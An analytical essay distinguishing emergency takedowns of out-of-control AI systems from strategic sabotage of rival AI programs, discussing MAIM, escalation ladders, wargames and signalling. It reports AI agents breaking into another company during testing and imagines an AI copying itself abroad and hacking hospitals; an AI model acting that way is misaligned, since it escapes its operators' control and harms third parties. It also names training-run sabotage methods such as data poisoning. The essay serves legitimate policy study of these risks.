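# Telling an emergency AI takedown apart from strategic sabotage of a rival's AI program

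## Two reasons to disable another country's AI system

Since 2023, several writers on AI policy have argued that a state should be ready to disable an AI system in another country by hacking it, damaging the building it runs in or, as a last resort, bombing that building. Some fear an AI that its own makers can no longer control, because the harm could spread far beyond the country that built it. Others fear an AI that works exactly as its makers intended and gives a rival state a lead in military or economic power. Either fear can lead to the same operation, and the targeted country may have no good way to tell which fear was behind it.

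In a hypothetical case, the cooling pumps stop early one morning in a large data center. The chips overheat, the servers shut down, and by noon technicians have worked out that someone abroad rewrote the software that runs the pumps.

Suppose an AI system in the data center had spent the previous two days copying itself onto computers in other countries and breaking into hospital networks there. The engineers on site had tried and failed to stop it. A neighboring state traced the break-ins to the data center and stopped the pumps to end them.

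Suppose instead that the AI had done nothing wrong. The engineers were nine weeks into training a new model and were happy with it. Intelligence officers in the neighboring state concluded that the finished model would leave their country years behind, so they stopped the pumps. The technicians find the same altered software and ruined chips.

Stopping the pumps to protect the hospitals is an *emergency takedown*, which means disabling an AI system that its operators no longer control, or the computers it runs on, to stop it from causing harm. Stopping them to halt the training is *strategic sabotage*, which means damaging or disabling a rival's AI project to deny the rival an advantage, whether or not the project is out of control. The acting state is the one that does the disabling, and the target state is the one that owns or hosts the data center.

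The evidence a state holds before it acts is more useful than its motive for telling the two acts apart. Motive is the obvious difference, but only officials know it, and governments will keep the documents that record it secret for decades. Before a takedown, the state should have records of an AI misbehaving, such as logs of the break-ins, which could be compared with the hospitals' own logs. Before an act of sabotage, it has estimates of the rival's progress, such as how many chips the building holds, how long the training has run, and how good the model is likely to be. Those estimates don't show whether anyone has lost control of the AI.

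Emergency takedowns and sabotage also have different end points. Once somebody can contain the system, a state that took it down for safety has no reason to disable it again. Sabotage works only as long as the delay lasts, so a saboteur has reason to strike again when the repairs are finished. But this difference lies more in intention than in what others can observe, because a takedown may also have to be permanent if the danger lies in the model itself and any restart would bring it back.

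An emergency takedown and an act of strategic sabotage may have the same target, tool, damage and secrecy. They may also bring the acting state the same benefit. A takedown in good faith still sets back the target state's AI program, and if the acting state has its own program, that program gains ground. An advantage to the acting state is therefore weak evidence about why it acted.

### Training runs, strikes and threats

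Developers make a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, in a training run, a computation in which a very large number of chips adjust the model's internal values to fit its data. A run can last for weeks or months. According to *Data Center Warfare*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, training can use clusters of more than 100,000 graphics processing units (the specialized chips that do the arithmetic), and a single run could come to need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. Few buildings in the world can support this, which makes them attractive targets.

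Once training ends, the model is a set of files that developers can copy onto other machines to answer users' queries. These machines need about half as much power as the training facility. An attack on a training run stops a model before it is finished, but an emergency takedown will usually target the machines running a finished model that is already acting in the world. Attacking one building may not be enough if copies exist elsewhere.

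Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A model that misbehaves for a minute before someone switches it off does not qualify, and neither does a model that attacks hospitals because its operators ordered it to. Real systems have already acted against their operators' intentions, as when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether operators can still stop a system is much harder to judge from another country.

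Military writers distinguish between preemptive and preventive first strikes. A preemptive strike responds to an imminent threat, such as an enemy fueling missiles to fire that day. A preventive strike responds to a threat that may arise later if the other side keeps building. Preemption has the better reputation because it is close to ordinary self-defense, whereas the threat behind a preventive strike may never arrive. Taking down an AI system that is already doing harm is closer to preemption, or simply to defense, while sabotaging an unfinished model is nearly always prevention.

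Writers on AI often call preventive action "preemptive". An article in The Dispatch (2025) placed at one end of the debate a policy of "military preemption" to make sure nobody can build human-level AI, which is prevention by the usual definition. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They wrote of "preemptive sabotage" in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, though the longer paper behind the article uses "preventive". A reader who takes "preemptive" literally will think the threat is nearer than the argument requires.

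Threatening such an attack is different from carrying one out. Deterrence means threatening a bad consequence so that another party leaves something undone. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a state arms its ally so that an invasion becomes harder to win. Deterrence by punishment makes whoever commits the act suffer for it afterwards, even if the act succeeds, as economic sanctions do to an aggressor.

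A threat to wreck a rival's training run is a threat of denial, because the project itself would fail. A threat to hit the rival's ports or power grid for starting the run would be a threat of punishment. MIRI, drawing on the strategist Michael Mazarr, treats denial as less escalatory than punishment when the threat of denial is credible. But it doubts that threats to sabotage AI projects would be credible enough, because developers can resume a sabotaged training run from the last good version.

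An emergency takedown targets a machine that its operators have lost control of and cannot stop, even if they want to, so it is not a form of deterrence. At most, deterrence can help prevent such accidents beforehand, by making a state more careful because it expects others to intervene.

### What has actually been proposed

The best-known proposal with a safety motive comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who believes that smarter-than-human AI, built with anything like present knowledge, would kill everyone. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an international agreement to stop frontier AI development. If a country outside the agreement went ahead, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk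 of large training runs. Accepting a small chance of nuclear war makes sense only on his premise that the alternative is human extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand would weigh these risks very differently.

According to MIRI, the plan also depends on practical premises: there must be some level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and interrupting it must keep smarter-than-human systems from being built.

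The plan applies to a data center whoever owns it, and the members would give up the same work that they were prepared to bomb others for. That puts it at the safety end of the range. It is still not an emergency takedown in the strict sense, because "rogue" describes a data center that breaks the rules, and the AI inside could be obedient at the time of the strike. The members would be acting on what the training run might lead to. These would be preventive strikes with a safety motive, although a commenter on a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* at the Effective Altruism Forum objected to them as "pre-emptive military strikes". They fall under neither of the two definitions given above, and a state that had never signed the treaty would have to take the motive on trust.

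*Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, deals with the strategic side. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration and now helps run CNAS's Indo-Pacific program. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes doesn't judge whether AGI will come. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, then works through four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing it, one of them is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it.

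His executive summary makes nine recommendations to US policymakers, none of which is to carry out a strike. The relevant one is to hold a scenario exercise, in which participants play through an imagined crisis, to test "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese effort to build AGI. Others include diplomatic channels with China about AI and better technical means of tracking how close anyone is to AGI.

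This proposal is strategic because the exercise would rehearse stopping China from developing AGI whether or not Chinese engineers had it under control. The next item on the list is preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first, and a government that expected Chinese AGI to escape control would have little use for a copy. Stokes does count large-scale loss of control among five mechanisms through which AGI could affect the rivalry, along with economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political aftereffects. He also argues that AGI would not automatically lead to geopolitical dominance. If he is right, the case for taking great risks to stop China from developing it is weaker.

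In the body of the report, Stokes ranks the ways a "laggard state" could interfere with the leader. It could sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Stokes writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" because, according to the Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама* ("Obama's adviser") by Dir.bg, states already accept them to some extent as a practice short of war. He ranks missiles and bombs last because they "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk" (quoted in TechRadar, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*). He adds that using them would cross a threshold that the United States and China have not crossed before.

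Stokes allows that the report's four phases may blur together, because AGI might emerge gradually and without anyone being able to observe it. This complicates the distinction between preemption and prevention, since a preemptive strike needs a recognizable moment when the threat becomes imminent, like the fueling of a missile. If there is no such moment for AGI, a state that wanted to wait for one would either act early, on a guess, or wait too long.

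Very little of this reached the headlines. TechRadar's headline attributed to Stokes a command to bomb Chinese data centers, and the summary under it hardened his "might not provoke" into a statement that cyberattacks "wouldn't result in full-scale retaliation". Wilkins's headline, which refers to considering strikes, is more accurate, but his article says Stokes assumes that AGI is inevitable, an assumption Stokes expressly avoids. An AI-generated entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), presented an option in a ranked list as a proposal. In China, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* read the report as raising the idea of a "preemptive strike".

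CNAS's own notice of the report, in *Sharper* (2026), errs in the other direction by leaving out the use of force altogether. Stokes wrote that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", and Dir.bg reports that he thinks policymakers should work through such scenarios in advance. The fair description is that he wants the US government to study whether and how it would attack, and that he regards bombing as the worst available option. This falls well short of recommending bombing, though it might not reassure an official in Beijing.

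### Fearing a rival's success and a rival's accident

Most governments that considered an operation like this would probably fear both that the rival would gain a decisive advantage and that it would lose control of its AI. In TIME, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine that Beijing has overtaken the American laboratories and is on the verge of building a superintelligence, an AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and can keep improving itself. They write that US security would be under threat "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control over what it was building". China would gain a decisive advantage if it kept control, and if it didn't, the accident might also harm other countries. Washington might then threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and they expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to do much the same if an American project came that close.

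Games provide some evidence about how people in that position reason. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises run by RAND, an American research organization, in which players respond to an AI crisis that poses an acute threat to US security or the economy. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. A later RAND report, also titled *Infinite Potential*, draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios. Exercises close to the one Stokes recommends therefore already exist, though their scenarios are broader than his question about stopping China.

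One of the five scenarios, Cyber Surprise, is very close to the mixed case. In the newsletter post *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, American intelligence learns that China has a powerful new AI for finding and repairing flaws in software. As the flaws are fixed, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit Taiwan and American banks, factories and telecommunications. The evidence points toward Beijing but is inconclusive. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, the AI may be acting beyond its operators' control, or a third party may be exploiting the confusion.

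The players, who took the roles of the president's top security officials in six sessions, never found out whether the AI was loose. Fear of a lasting shift in the balance of power was enough for many of them to favor sabotaging the Chinese system anyway, or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before losing it. Six sessions of role-play are thin evidence about what a real cabinet would do, since the players don't have to live with the retaliation.

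A state with both fears will have a strong incentive to mention only the accident when it explains its action, and it may even be sincere. A useful question is what it would do if the target state's engineers regained control the same afternoon. A state that had acted only because of the accident would let them restart the pumps, perhaps after some checks. In the situation that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine, the United States would still have its reason for sabotage even if Beijing reported that it had regained control of the system.

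## How mutual assured AI malfunction is meant to work

MAIM rests on two fears that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described in TIME, that a rival will control its superintelligence and that it will fail to control it. They published the full theory in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 and revised it in April. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies AI training data. The paper also discusses keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and competing with China in chips and military technology.

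### The argument in four steps

1. If a rival state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, the survival of other states is at risk.
2. If the rival builds one and loses control of it, their survival is also at risk.
3. Other states will therefore act to disable the project before it succeeds, and they have the means to do so.
4. A state that expects this will not make the attempt.

If a rival keeps control of its AI, the fear is mostly about the weapons it could build. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the theory, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) imagine a state that alone has superhuman AI scientists and engineers. It could invent new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might even be able to destroy a nuclear-armed rival without suffering retaliation. They add that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia.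 In the Lawfare podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave examples of how AI could limit retaliation: it could help locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defense good enough to blunt a nuclear response.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collects the arguments for and against each step. Delaney points out that governments can keep nuclear command systems off any network, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably miss some of it. Dozens of warheads might survive, in which case even a superintelligence might not give its owner complete dominance, and rivals would have less reason to panic.

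Both fears apply to what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Today, AI helps human researchers. On the podcast, Hendrycks imagined replacing about 200 OpenAI researchers with 100,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. That would equal ten million people, or 50,000 times the original staff. Progress would speed up by far less, because experiments also need chips and time, but even a much smaller speedup could turn a lead of a few months into one of many years. With so little human oversight, the developers might also lose control of what they were building.

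For now, states seem to have the means to interfere with rivals' AI programs. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centers are hard to put underground because they produce so much heat, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

It is more doubtful whether the threatened state would give up. Delaney splits the theory into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China trying to stop it. He puts the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment at about 70%. If it did, he sees a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of them hold. These are one analyst's guesses, but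 his last claim raises a possibility that the four-step version leaves out, which is that the leading state could hit back instead of giving up or going ahead quietly.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They arrange the options on an escalation ladder, a list of hostile steps from mildest to most severe.

Espionage is the lowest rung of the escalation ladder. It does no damage, but the higher rungs depend on it, because a state has to know which project matters before it can target that project. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that American AI development is already "an open book" to China.

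The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders interfere with a project so that the finished model is worse than it should have been. Training runs also go badly for ordinary reasons, so the developers might never find out about the sabotage.

An overt cyberattack stops the work in an obvious way, such as by disabling the cooling or the power supply. The stopped pumps in the hypothetical data center are an example. An attack is still overt if the technicians can see that someone attacked them but don't know who did it.

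Physical strikes on the data center or the power plants that supply it are a further escalation. On the podcast, Hendrycks called them "pretty needless," saying an attacker could disable the surrounding power plant without them.

The top rung is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens targets unrelated to AI or enters an ordinary military confrontation. Deterrence then shifts from denial to punishment, which brings all the risks of a conventional crisis.

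Delaney's version of the ladder includes steps that Hendrycks rarely mentions in public, such as assassinating AI researchers and, at the far end, using nuclear weapons against AI infrastructure or detonating them at high altitude to destroy electronics across a continent. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

The ladder is also meant to be a way to communicate. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if talks have failed to settle what is unacceptable, a mild attack can show the rival that it has crossed a line. Covert sabotage can't do this if the developers mistake it for bad luck, though it still delays the project.

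### Measures to keep the regime stable

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think threats alone would keep the peace, and propose several measures to stop a maiming attack from turning into a war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that each knows how far the others are prepared to go and nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. It also recommends keeping large stocks of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, because deterrence works only on those who care about the consequences.

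Developers should build the largest data centers in remote places. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, in which the superpowers came to target each other's military bases instead of cities. If a data center shares a power plant with a city, an attack on the plant also cuts power to homes and hospitals, and the government will find it much harder to leave the attack unanswered.

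Under MAIM, states should also avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage. This is the oddest of the measures, since it means leaving a state's most valuable technology open to attack. The reasoning is that a project safe from hackers is still exposed to missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja add that hardening takes a great deal of time and money, and that a state that did it while refusing to negotiate would be confirming its "belligerent intentions". But the state itself might see hardening as ordinary prudence.

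This advice is in tension with another part of the strategy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarizes the paper, recommends that developers guard model weights (the files that make up a trained model) like classified intelligence, to keep terrorists from getting them. The two are compatible if security is strong enough to stop a criminal gang but too weak to stop a major intelligence service. Hendrycks seems to want roughly this. He told Frazier and colleagues that security able to keep out a superpower would take many years, make the United States uncompetitive, and reduce stability. But a company can't easily keep out criminals while remaining open to intelligence services, particularly if criminals can buy or steal the better tools.

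Another measure is to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services, so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves customers. This could be difficult because an intelligence recursion would consist largely of many copies of a finished model doing research, and from outside, a data center running them might look much like one running a chatbot.

For this reason Hendrycks and colleagues also propose inspections and joint off-switches, which several states would control together under agreed rules. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand such arrangements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls a similar regime "Threat of Sabotage", argues that stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's projects and to sabotage them. Inspections would help each side see the other's projects, and states could keep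 those projects open to sabotage by not hardening them against attack.

### The comparison with mutual assured destruction

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. This ability to retaliate, called second-strike capability, makes attacking first suicidal. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym largely for the allusion and that MAIM differs from MAD in many ways.

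| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes the attack | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress toward superintelligence |
| What the attack destroys | The rival's country | The rival's AI project |
| Does it need a second strike? | Yes | No |
| Does it need attribution? | Yes | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify an agreement |

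A state that deters by retaliation needs weapons that survive an attack, and it needs to know who launched the attack. MAIM requires neither, because the sabotage doesn't come in response to an earlier attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, in which the United States did not wait for Iran to use a bomb. They also argue that sabotage deters even when it is anonymous. A company that expects someone to ruin its training run has a reason not to spend billions of dollars on it, even if it can't name the hackers. However, an anonymous attack is a poor way to send the escalation ladder's message, because the target state won't know whose demands it has to meet.

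*Superintelligence Strategy* does not always keep to this distinction. Its conclusion refers to a "retaliatory response", which is the language of MAD.

Some simple mathematics shows how much MAIM gives up by threatening only the project. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear power that is considering a first strike. It gains V if the strike works, which happens with probability π. It suffers destruction D if the strike fails, and it pays a cost I either way. Striking is worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, so V has to exceed

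V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has an even chance of working (π = 0.5), V* is 102. If the other side has a secure second strike and π falls to 0.01, V* rises to 10,000, and hardly any prize is worth the risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats the race to AGI as different from MAD, because a state that falls behind has no second strike. If the leader succeeds, it dominates the other state in every field, and if the leader's AI escapes control, both states suffer. Waiting is therefore unsafe, unlike under MAD. MAIM would give the state that is behind another option, which is to wreck the leader's project.

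The same formula applies to the leader's decision to try for superintelligence, with π as the chance that the project survives sabotage. If the leader loses only the project when it is sabotaged, D is zero and V* is I / π. With the same numbers, an attempt with a 1% chance of success is justified for any prize above 100, whereas the nuclear attacker needed a prize of 10,000. MAIM is therefore a much weaker deterrent than MAD at the same odds, and the prize may be dominance over the whole world.

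Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues have made the same point in words. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having it destroyed, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might choose methods less dangerous than recursion to avoid the worst attacks. This reply is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than that no state will try. To deter every attempt, the rivals would have to push π very close to zero or threaten something besides the project, which means going to the top of the ladder.

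Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption", though by the usual military definitions it is mostly prevention. They argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotaging it self-defense. Their best candidate for a red line, a stated threshold meant to trigger a response when crossed, is the start of a recursion.

How close this comes to preemption depends on how fast a recursion would go. David Abecassis of MIRI has warned that it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which leaves rivals time to respond. But if it takes years, the danger is not imminent in the usual sense on the day the recursion begins, and if it takes a week, the danger is imminent but there is very little time to respond. In either case outsiders would have to notice that it had begun, and Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence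 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, questions whether they could.

### No separate category for an emergency

Under the four-step argument, loss of control and loss of advantage are equally good grounds for a state to attack a rival's project. A figure near the end of *Superintelligence Strategy* lists MAIM as the remedy for both superweapons and losing control of a recursion. Delaney likewise reasons that China would be no better off under a misaligned American superintelligence (one pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) than under a dominant United States.

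If the two outcomes are equally bad for the rival, the probability of losing control doesn't matter. Suppose the rival thinks the project will escape control with probability p, and expects to lose A if the project stays under control and B if it escapes. Its expected loss is (1 − p)A + pB, which equals A for any p when A and B are equal. A state that reasons this way would be as ready to attack a perfectly safe project as a hopelessly unsafe one, and would not need to find out which it was attacking.

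An emergency takedown depends almost entirely on that question, whereas MAIM responds to the prospect of losing control of an unfinished system. The evidence for acting would be the same estimates of progress that a saboteur uses, along with any sign that a recursion has started. The attack on the cooling pumps would count as a maiming attack whether it was meant to protect hospitals or to stop a training run.

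The theory did not have to be built this way, because the two dangers differ in whom they threaten. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, a state that keeps control of its AI could undermine the security of its rivals, while a state that loses control could undermine the security of all states, including its own. A government that had lost control might welcome help in shutting the system down, or at least tolerate it, but it would always resist an attempt to take away an advantage.

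In discussing biological weapons, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI with expert skill in virology probably wouldn't lead superpowers to sabotage each other, because both would be threatened if terrorists got hold of it and both would gain from cooperating. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI that has escaped everyone's control. Yet he lists loss of control, along with the fear that a rival will succeed, as a reason for deterring that rival.

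He said states might accept an attempt at superintelligence if it were multilateral or came with a clear commitment to share the benefits. Sharing would reduce the fear of being dominated, but it would not make the AI any easier to control.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that threats may have no effect on an AI that has escaped. It recommends monitoring for escaped systems and preparing dedicated teams, with resources already in place, to respond to them. Such plans would serve an emergency takedown and could exist alongside MAIM, but they would need their own rules on when to act and when to stop.

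### Describing sabotage and preparing for it

In an FAQ, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they advocate attacks on AI projects and say they are describing a dynamic that will arise between states whether or not anyone wants it. Hendrycks likewise told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and not what China was discussing at the time. This differs slightly from the claim in the paper's abstract that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the leading AI powers.

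Delaney separates a descriptive claim, that states will restrain each other through sabotage, from a normative claim, that people should try to bring this about and make it stable. He is right that *Superintelligence Strategy* makes both, since it also recommends measures to make its forecast come true. It advises states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks for disabling AI projects so that they won't have to resort to missiles. An appendix provides a metric, the number of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. On the podcast, Hendrycks said it would make sense for the United States to improve its spying on foreign AI programs and to develop cyberattacks on data centers and the power plants around them, to make the deterrent more credible.

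The denial is fair in a narrow sense. "Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't call for an attack on any existing project, and it consistently presents missile strikes as something to avoid. Advising a country to build weapons for deterrence is also different from advising it to use them, as nuclear strategists have long argued. A Center for AI Safety website urges policymakers to "put this strategy into action," but that could refer to the chip controls and inspections as easily as to the cyberattacks.

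Still, the comparison with nuclear weapons helps Hendrycks and Khoja less than it might seem to, because MAIM allows for its milder attacks to take place, whereas a nuclear deterrent has failed if anyone uses it. They recommend "escalating interventions" against a state that keeps racing despite the threats, and they write that if a rival's AIs were autonomously building the next generation of AI, "disruption would clearly be warranted". They are therefore advocating an attack under a condition that does not depend on whether the rival has lost control.

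## Why the target state cannot easily tell the two apart

After an attack on a data center, the host government has to work out why it happened before deciding how to respond. Without the acting state's files, it must rely on the damage, the timing, whatever the other side has announced, and its own records of what the AI was doing beforehand. Most of this evidence would look much the same after an emergency takedown as after strategic sabotage, and a careful saboteur could fake several of the signs that would otherwise point to an emergency.

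### What the target state can observe

The attacker's choice of system is probably the best first clue. An attack on a finished model that has been acting in the outside world fits an emergency better than an attack on a half-trained model, which can't yet have done much. But models also misbehave before release, as OpenAI's agents did during testing in July 2026. One building may also house both the cluster that trains the next model and the machines that run the current one. And a saboteur has reasons to attack a finished model too, especially if the developers are using it to design its successor.

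Cutting the power, stopping the cooling or wiping files would serve either an emergency takedown or sabotage, and in both cases the acting state would rather hack a building than bomb it. Some methods clearly point to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways to spoil a training run, such as poisoning the data, corrupting the model's weights or making the chips fail more often. These would be little use to someone trying to quickly stop an AI from attacking hospitals. But developers are also the least likely to notice these methods.

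An emergency takedown should come soon after the AI misbehaves, whereas a saboteur would attack when the loss would do the most damage, such as in the last weeks of a training run. An attack when nothing had gone wrong with the AI is strong evidence against a claim of emergency. An attack soon after an incident is much weaker evidence for one, because a saboteur may have waited for an incident to use as cover, and a laboratory that has a failure every month gives a saboteur many chances.

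The breadth of the damage is useful evidence only if the target state knows where the AI was running. An escaped AI may have copies in dozens of places, all of which have to be shut down, so an emergency takedown could hit every large data center in the country and look like an attempt to cripple an industry. A saboteur may need to hit only the building where the rival trains its best model, which would look restrained. Damage to a chip factory, or to a laboratory that never had a copy, would be hard to explain as an emergency measure.

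Reversible damage is weak evidence of good faith. A power cut may delay the developers by a day, while overheated chips can delay them by months. A state that only wanted to stop an AI would probably choose the power cut, if it had time to choose and didn't need to destroy the model. But a saboteur who fears retaliation may also prefer a series of short interruptions, and the target state would see that pattern only after several attacks.

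A state that carries out an emergency takedown has a good reason to announce it, since other countries may be hosting copies of the AI and need to know. A saboteur might say nothing and hope that the developers blame their own engineers, or might announce an emergency that never happened. A private warning before the attack would be better evidence than an announcement afterwards, because it would let the operators protect the project as well as switch the system off themselves, and a saboteur would not want the project protected. But an honest state may also skip the warning, because it takes time and an AI that can read its operators' messages might see it.

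The target state also has its own records of what the AI did. If its engineers had spent two days failing to stop the system, a claim of emergency would not surprise them. But the company may have played down the problem to its own government, and the attack may have destroyed the logs. The engineers might also believe they were an hour from regaining control. Their government could then accept that there was an incident but think the attack was unnecessary and look for another motive.

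### Signals that are expensive to fake

Political scientists have studied a similar problem with weapons, called the security dilemma. A government that arms to protect itself can frighten its neighbors, who arm in response and leave everyone less safe. The dilemma is worst when the weapons needed for defense are also good for attack. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied to this sort of objection that some cases were clear even if nobody could draw a precise line between offensive and defensive weapons. Among attacks on AI, slowly poisoning the training data is clearly sabotage, but stopping the pumps could be either sabotage or an emergency takedown.

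One possible solution is to limit what the takedown tool can do. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the back, so that they could not start a fight. The AI equivalent might be a tool that can pause a data center for a day but can't damage its chips or files. A state with only this tool would be poorly equipped for sabotage, but it also couldn't deal with a model that had to be destroyed.

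Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal benign motives without endangering themselves only if offense and defense are visibly different and neither has the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers have a large advantage against data centers. If they are right, a state that gave up its more destructive tools to prove its good faith would be taking a real risk.

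If the target state can't infer the motive from the tool, it might be able to infer it from the acting state's other behavior. Game theorists call a bare statement cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing to make it, it commits nobody and it can't be checked. A costly signal is an act that an honest state would be willing to perform but a dishonest one would not, because it would lose too much. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by accepting a loss in advance, for example by mobilizing troops, or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, as when voters punish a broken promise. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind.

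The leaders in Fearon's model are trying to show how much they care about something. A state that has disabled a foreign AI has to show why it did so. Spending a lot of money doesn't prove that, because a saboteur who thinks superintelligence will settle the balance of power for a century would also spend a lot. The acting state needs a signal that does little harm to the sender unless the sender is a saboteur.

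Suppose the attack sets the target state's program back by nine months. If the acting state then pauses its own comparable project for nine months, it gives up most of the advantage it gained. This is a modest sacrifice for a state that only wanted to stop a dangerous system, but it defeats the purpose of sabotage. The acting state could also promise in advance to pay for the damage if an independent inquiry finds that there was no emergency. This promise would tie its hands in Fearon's sense, as long as it couldn't control the inquiry.

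Disclosing evidence also has drawbacks. To prove that an AI was out of control, the acting state may have to reveal how it knew, which would help the target state find and close the gap in its security. The evidence might also alarm the target state even if it proves the emergency, for example if logs show that foreign hackers had been inside the data center for a year.

Even costly signals may be less persuasive in practice than in models. When countries capable of building nuclear weapons have sent costly signals that they wanted only nuclear energy, other states do not seem to have changed their beliefs much.

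### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change the target state's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are how likely the target state thinks an emergency is, compared with sabotage, before it looks at the details of the attack. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the attack was an emergency takedown than if it was sabotage. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless for telling them apart.

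The numbers here are invented, and the calculation multiplies the signals' ratios, which assumes the signals are independent. Suppose the target state initially expects one in five such attacks to be an emergency takedown, which is odds of 1:4.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the new evidence | Odds of emergency to sabotage | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 : 4 | 80% |
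| The acting state publicly claims an emergency | 1.2 | 1.2 : 4 | 77% |
| The damage stops at one cluster | 2 | 2.4 : 4 | 62.5% |
| The acting state supplies evidence that the target state can check | 10 | 24 : 4 | 14% |

The likelihood ratio would be 1.2 if, for instance, 60% of states carrying out emergency takedowns publicly claimed an emergency and 50% of saboteurs did the same. Such a claim is very weak evidence of an emergency takedown. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) uses a model of crisis bargaining to argue that even cheap talk from an adversary can affect what a state believes about the adversary's intentions.

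The ratio of 2 for limited damage assumes that the AI was running only on that cluster. If it had spread elsewhere, leaving the other copies alone would be evidence of sabotage, and the ratio would fall below 1.

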